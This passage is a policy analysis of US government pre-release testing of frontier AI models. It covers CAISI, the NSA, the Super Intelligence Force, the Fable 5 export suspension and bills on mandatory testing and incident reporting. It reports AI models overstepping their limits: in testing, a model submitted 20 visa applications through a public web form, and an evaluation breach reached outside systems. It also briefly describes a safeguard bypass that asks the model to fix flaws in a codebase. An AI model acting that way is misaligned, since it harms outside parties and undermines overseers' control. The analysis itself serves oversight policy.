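CAISI did, however, publish at least one assessment of a particular model after the reported instruction. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, covers a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In May, CAISI had estimated that the best Chinese model was eight months behind, so the July result was less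 flattering to American developers.

That assessment appears to be the last. CAISI's page still featured it on 24 November, even though other Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, had come out since. The reported reason for the halt was temporary, and the White House says it finished the framework by 1 August, so one would have expected assessments to resume in the autumn. Officials may have extended the halt. AP mentions departures, so CAISI may also have had too few people left to finish the work.

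The halt mainly deprived the public of comparisons with Chinese models, because CAISI already kept its findings on unreleased American models confidential.

### How much money does CAISI have?

AP gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, Gold as less than $15 million, and Transformer as about $15 million. Most of the difference comes from a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million, and CAISI also has $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their technology. Transformer spreads the loan over two years and adds $5 million of it to this year's appropriation.

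The comparisons with UK AISI differ for the same reason. AP reports that CAISI gets about an eighth as much, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer reports that UK AISI gets "almost six times" as much as CAISI, which implies a little under $90 million. The outlets therefore disagree mainly about the American budget.

CAISI has about 30 staff, and UK AISI has at least three times as many. On these rough figures, CAISI has $500,000 per employee and UK AISI has up to twice that, which leaves UK AISI more to spend on computing power and outside research. Besides testing American models, CAISI's small staff assesses foreign ones, writes guidance and, according to NIST, helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it.

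The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, about a quarter of UK AISI's. Lawmakers wanted more, but House rules barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Neither appeared to have become law by early December.

### Should the NSA or CAISI lead the testing?

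Gold reports that some officials want testing to go through the NSA, while others think CAISI is the only agency with the right staff for it.

The NSA's advantage is that it follows the hacking methods of foreign intelligence services and has secure facilities for tests based on that knowledge. CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but CAISI is part of a standards institute, so it probably has to borrow much of the classified material, and perhaps the secure facilities. Keeping the work inside one agency also means that fewer people handle an unreleased model that is good at hacking.

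This argument is strong only for cyber tests. The Energy Department has the expertise on nuclear weapons, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security have helped CAISI with biology. The NSA's secrecy could also make its findings less useful, since a company's engineers who lack security clearances might learn too little to fix the model. Gold's sources expect the agency's rules on sensitive information to complicate testing. Companies might also hesitate to show their models' weaknesses to an agency that hacks foreign computers.

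CAISI's supporters first cite its staff. In July, Transformer wrote that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who led its work on AI safety. Gold's later report describes him as CAISI's former adviser. This advantage depends on a few individuals, and a centre without a permanent director will find it harder to replace them.

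They also value CAISI's openness. Budd argues that published findings help outside researchers and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Publishing a test also lets outside researchers find mistakes in it, whereas only people with clearances can find mistakes in the NSA's tests. The case for openness doesn't apply to CAISI's reports to American developers, which would be confidential whichever agency wrote them.

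CAISI also has the companies' trust. OpenAI has talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and in June it publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Trust matters a great deal while testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the tester can stay away. But companies may like CAISI partly because it can't hold up a release. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that developers might worry about security officials judging a model risky and delaying its release. OpenAI's support shows that CAISI is easy to work with, but not that it tests models better than other agencies would.

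Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that CAISI is essential for risks that only a government can measure properly, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. That is a good reason for the government to test models but a less convincing reason to prefer CAISI, since the NSA and the Energy Department hold far more of the secrets such a test would need.

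The most sensible arrangement is probably to divide the work by subject, with the NSA leading the classified cyber tests and CAISI leading the unclassified ones and remaining the companies' contact. President Biden's 2024 memorandum did roughly this, and Budd asks for something similar in his letter. The October practices show that the NSA, CISA and CAISI can at least write guidance together.

Dividing the work would not settle what happens when one agency finds a problem and the other does not. Suppose the NSA finds that a model falls below the threshold for hacking, while CAISI finds that a novice can easily get past the model's safeguards against biological misuse. Because of the NSA's finding, the order would not cover the model, and the developer could release it immediately, whether or not it acted on CAISI's finding.

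### Secrecy and political independence

A government tester can be politically independent or under political pressure whether or not it publishes its results. In 2025, CAISI published its comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, and Lutnick used it to announce that American AI dominates. Publication did not keep politics out, but it let outsiders compare his claim with the figures.

The reported instruction of June 2026 concerned secrecy and did not change the testing itself. Burns's removal raised the question of independence, as did two reports that autumn. On 12 October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, AP cited two former officials who said that CAISI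 staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials may have been describing the same change, but AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI.

Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others expected the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, and the British example gives this second group some support. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Despite these ties, UK AISI has still published test results, including some that embarrassed developers.

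Unlike UK AISI's staff, CAISI's staff saw their director, Burns, lose his job after four days. There is no public case of the White House changing a CAISI finding. The larger danger may be that evaluators who saw what happened to Burns might soften an unwelcome result without being told to.

Each problem needs its own remedy. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, but the NSA's tests would stay classified. Requiring agencies to publish a short summary of every test would inform the public, but the White House could still dismiss the person who signed the summary.

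### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to Trump and Wiles. He became director of national intelligence in August 2026 and previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other officials in the group: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

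Most of what is known about its charter comes from press reports. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as additional members, and says Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are taking part from outside government. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the four leaders' careers as mainly in law, investment and business. None of the people named so far comes from CAISI.

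The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It must also look at risks to sectors including finance, energy, transport, farming and water. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The deadline could be later, because the White House told AP only in November that Trump had formally established the Force.

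For red-teaming, the most important item in the reported charter is whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past safeguards. The October practices only invite companies to report what their agents do. A legal requirement would need a sensible threshold for reporting, because users constantly try to get past the safeguards of popular chatbots and agencies could not read a report on every attempt.

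The Force itself can't impose such a duty. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority, so its power depends on the president's attention. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the Force a role in enforcing the White House Accord. Two months later, members of the administration's task force met the signatories and set the first deadlines, which they could do because the companies agreed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

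Clayton's appointment could shift testing further towards the intelligence agencies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that these agencies had sought a bigger part in evaluating advanced models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place on the Force and the charter's mention of civil liberties only partly address this concern. El Cronista reports that Clayton has cited finance as an example because its regulators developed their risk models jointly with the firms they oversee. However, those regulators also have legal authority over banks and brokers.

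Trump has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The White House told AP about the request, but the report's scope, deadline and relation to the Force's own report do not appear to be public. The two reports may not be fully independent. Sacks is one of the Force's outside participants, and AP reports that he also sits on Trump's technology advisory council, which is apparently the President's Council. He has warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

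## How voluntary is cooperation?

Cooperation on testing is legally voluntary. As of early December 2026, no federal statute appeared to require developers to submit models for government testing before release, and the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, compares the main bills that would require such testing, which were still proposals.

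A developer that refuses to cooperate is still subject to powers that the government holds for other purposes. In 2026, officials used export controls to take a model off the market and procurement rules to label its developer a security risk. They also reportedly asked two companies to let American agencies test new models before British agencies did.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a public version of Claude Mythos 5, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too strong for general release. On 12 June, days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a directive requiring any foreign national to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, to use either model. The rule also applied inside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's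 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. It presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

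The directive did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government credited the discovery to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Such requests are hard to block because programmers make them every day and a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

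Anthropic said the demonstration it saw had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

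The argument is persuasive if Anthropic described the evidence correctly, because testers have found ways past the safeguards of several leading models that stayed on sale. But the company had an interest in making the flaw sound small, and the government does not appear to have published its own account.

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June the department let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, though Mythos 5 remained restricted to vetted US organisations. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* quotes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks". The company had also agreed to work with the government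 on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither side said what technical changes had been made, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic repaired a serious weakness or officials concluded that it was a minor one.

Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The June order gives nobody the power to approve a model. Export law is a separate authority, but it is uncertain whether it extends that far. Ghaffary and Eastland write that the directive raised legal questions about using export controls to regulate access to AI models, and the talks ended the dispute without a court ruling on those questions. This administration or another could therefore try the same method again.

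Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration, which Ghaffary and Eastland describe as a response to government pressure. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". The government had only made a request, but a request is much harder to refuse when a competitor's best public model has just gone offline.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

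Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier, over the company's limits on what the armed forces could do with Claude. Anthropic refused to drop those limits, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. In March 2026, after an attempt to renegotiate Anthropic's contract failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

The designation is a procurement measure that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems if an adversary might use the supplier's products for sabotage or spying. It does not stop the supplier from selling to the public. The government generally reserves the label for firms connected with foreign adversaries. This was reportedly its first public use against an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which relays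 court reporting by larger outlets.

Anthropic sued in a federal district court in California and filed a narrower challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, three appeals judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, saying Anthropic had "not satisfied the stringent requirements". But a federal judge, apparently in the California case, paused the designation with a preliminary injunction. Neither ruling settled whether the designation was lawful, and the litigation was still under way in July.

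A company can refuse to let the military use its model in certain ways and still want the government to check whether the model helps people build weapons. In practice, the two issues are hard to keep apart because the same institutions are involved in both. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that called Anthropic a security risk also decides whether the June order covers Anthropic's models. Because of the dispute, the Energy Department reviewed its work with Anthropic, which included the nuclear classifier. Some officials also linked Collin Burns's removal from CAISI to the dispute.

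Developers also have reason to be suspicious, because capability evaluations often need a version of the model with reduced safeguards. A military user who objects to the developer's limits might want that version. Unless the terms of access clearly restrict use to testing, a developer could worry that sharing the model for evaluation gives the military a version the developer had refused to sell.

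Despite the lawsuit, Anthropic was still working with the US government to red-team Fable 5 about three months after the designation.

### The request to test in America first

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partner countries, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes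 out".

No official is reported to have cited a law. The reasoning resembles that of the June order, which lets agencies examine a covered model before "other trusted partners" receive it, but that procedure is also voluntary. According to Politico's report, as relayed by enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, the companies had to either withhold models from a well-resourced tester or displease the White House.

Anthropic seems to have complied with the request. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that the company had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for US organisations only, and that this was the first time UK AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. It declined to comment on Politico's report, so the link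 between the request and the launch terms is an inference. OpenAI also declined to comment, but UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. His account is compatible with the official's statement if American agencies had tested the model first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds no confirmation from the administration or the companies. No document containing the request or its withdrawal appears to be public.

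The American reasoning makes sense for a model that is unusually good at hacking, since the model could leak while US networks remain unpatched. But the request was bad for safety, because UK AISI had found many of the jailbreaks that developers fixed. If a developer has to wait for American tests to finish before giving UK AISI access, it may launch the model before UK AISI has had time to attack the safeguards.

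### What companies gain and what they risk

OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to test with federal agencies, and were doing so well before these confrontations. The government can supply knowledge that a company lacks, such as the NNSA's nuclear indicators. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the June order's framework to get closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies. Testing may also help sales, since an agency that has already examined a model probably needs less persuading to buy it.

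Early warning may be the most valuable benefit. A developer that hears about a weakness before launch can fix it quietly. Anthropic heard about the alleged weakness in Fable 5 after launch and had to withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company had announced 11 days earlier that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

Government testing also lends a company credibility. Anthropic cited the US government's role in the red-teaming when it defended Fable 5, although this did not stop another part of the government from suspending the model. Companies that cooperate may also help shape the rules that later bind them. Lutnick's letter, for instance, gives Anthropic a role in developing protocols for future models.

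Besides delay and leaks, a company risks officials using the findings against it. The report behind the Fable 5 directive apparently came from a business partner, not a government test, but other developers may still conclude that anyone they let attack a model could give officials grounds to suspend it. They might then give testers less time, or less information about known weaknesses. One remedy would be a published rule that a flaw found in joint testing does not by itself lead to sanctions if the developer fixes it promptly. The published descriptions of CAISI's agreements contain no such protection.

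These incentives are strong for a large company with federal customers and a reputation to protect, but much weaker for a small developer that sells nothing to the government and releases its model's parameters for anyone to download. Voluntary testing will therefore tend to miss some of the developers the government knows least about.

### Bills that would require testing

Some developers say they want binding rules. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. In its June statement on Fable 5, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both companies experienced government control without such a process shortly before or after taking these positions. A statute would also bind their competitors, so their support is partly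 self-interested.

At least four proposals in Congress would go beyond voluntary testing, and they differ mainly in who does the testing and what happens afterwards.

| Proposal | Who would test | Effect on release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | Before two House committees |
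| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators based inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model would need approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | House bill, revised by one of its two original sponsors |

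The American AI Security Act is closest to a compulsory version of the June order. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Unlike the order, the bill covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

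The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier by having evaluators test models before a company uses them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills they compare, but they criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. They also write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That description fits what happened to Fable 5 better than the June order.

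Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft from Senate negotiations that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would instead leave stronger state laws in place. State laws currently add transparency and audit requirements but no duty to test with federal agencies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements its 2025 frontier AI law to influence policy elsewhere.

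### Could any of them pass?

The midterm elections of 3 November made binding rules more likely, though they are still not likely to become law soon. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill the current Congress has not passed by then.

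A united Democratic party would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require in practice. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which at full attendance means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans are sympathetic. Lawler co-sponsored Gottheimer's bill, and Representative Celeste Maloy is behind the SAFE AI Act. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there are bipartisan openings, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

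### An obligation without a penalty

The administration has moved towards making incident reports mandatory. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that during testing one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The next day the Super Intelligence Force told Axios that companies had to disclose and repair such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted that the statement mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement.

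A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published explicitly voluntary incident practices. The next day, the Force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If the Force was still considering a requirement, its earlier "obligation" was probably a political demand with no specific legal duty behind it. Companies may comply anyway, since the Fable 5 case showed what else the government can do.

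The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require operators of the largest commercial systems to report serious incidents within 15 days to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

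The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the reporting duty might not have applied to that breach, which began inside an evaluation of an unreleased model. An exemption for tests has some merit, because companies might test less if they had to report every strange result to a regulator. It would make more sense to exempt only incidents that stay inside the test environment and to require a report whenever an agent reaches an outsider's systems.

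### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory cooperation argue that a voluntary system depends most on the developers with the least reason to join. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) makes this point about independent monitors inside AI companies, which he wants the law to require at all companies. Gottheimer adds that private testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is evidence for his point about clearances.

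A statute could also protect companies. Under current arrangements, a developer can receive a directive without a stated reason and negotiate privately to get out of it. The American AI Security Act would set the government a deadline and let the developer release its model if the government missed it. A well-drafted law could also require written reasons and allow an appeal. For a company that already cooperates, such a law might be less of a burden than the present uncertainty.

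Opponents worry about speed and foreign competition. Critics of the Fable 5 suspension said it gave Chinese developers of open models valuable time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit. A short, predictable review would do less harm than an abrupt suspension, but it would apply to many more models. Agencies may also lack the staff to test them all, and an agency that falls behind must either delay releases or let models through unexamined. Under the American AI Security Act, the models would go through, which protects developers but means the duty would have little effect if the NSA were short of staff.

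Compelling companies to cooperate could also make the tests worse. The most productive tests so far relied on companies volunteering much more than access to their models. A law can require access, but that kind of help is harder to require. Developers who fear a blocked release might provide only what the law requires.

Political misuse is a more serious danger. The power to block a model would belong to the same executive branch that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, and officials could use a safety review to punish a company for an unrelated disagreement. This is a stronger argument against broad discretion than against compulsory testing, because the government already used export controls to suspend Fable 5 without any new law. Congress would reduce the danger by limiting the blocking power to stated technical grounds and letting courts review each decision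 quickly.

The best case is for a narrow duty requiring developers to submit models above a published capability threshold for a fixed period of testing, while work on safeguards could remain voluntary. This would bring in developers who now stay away, and the government would not have to approve every release. The tester would need enough staff, which Congress can fund whether or not it makes testing compulsory.
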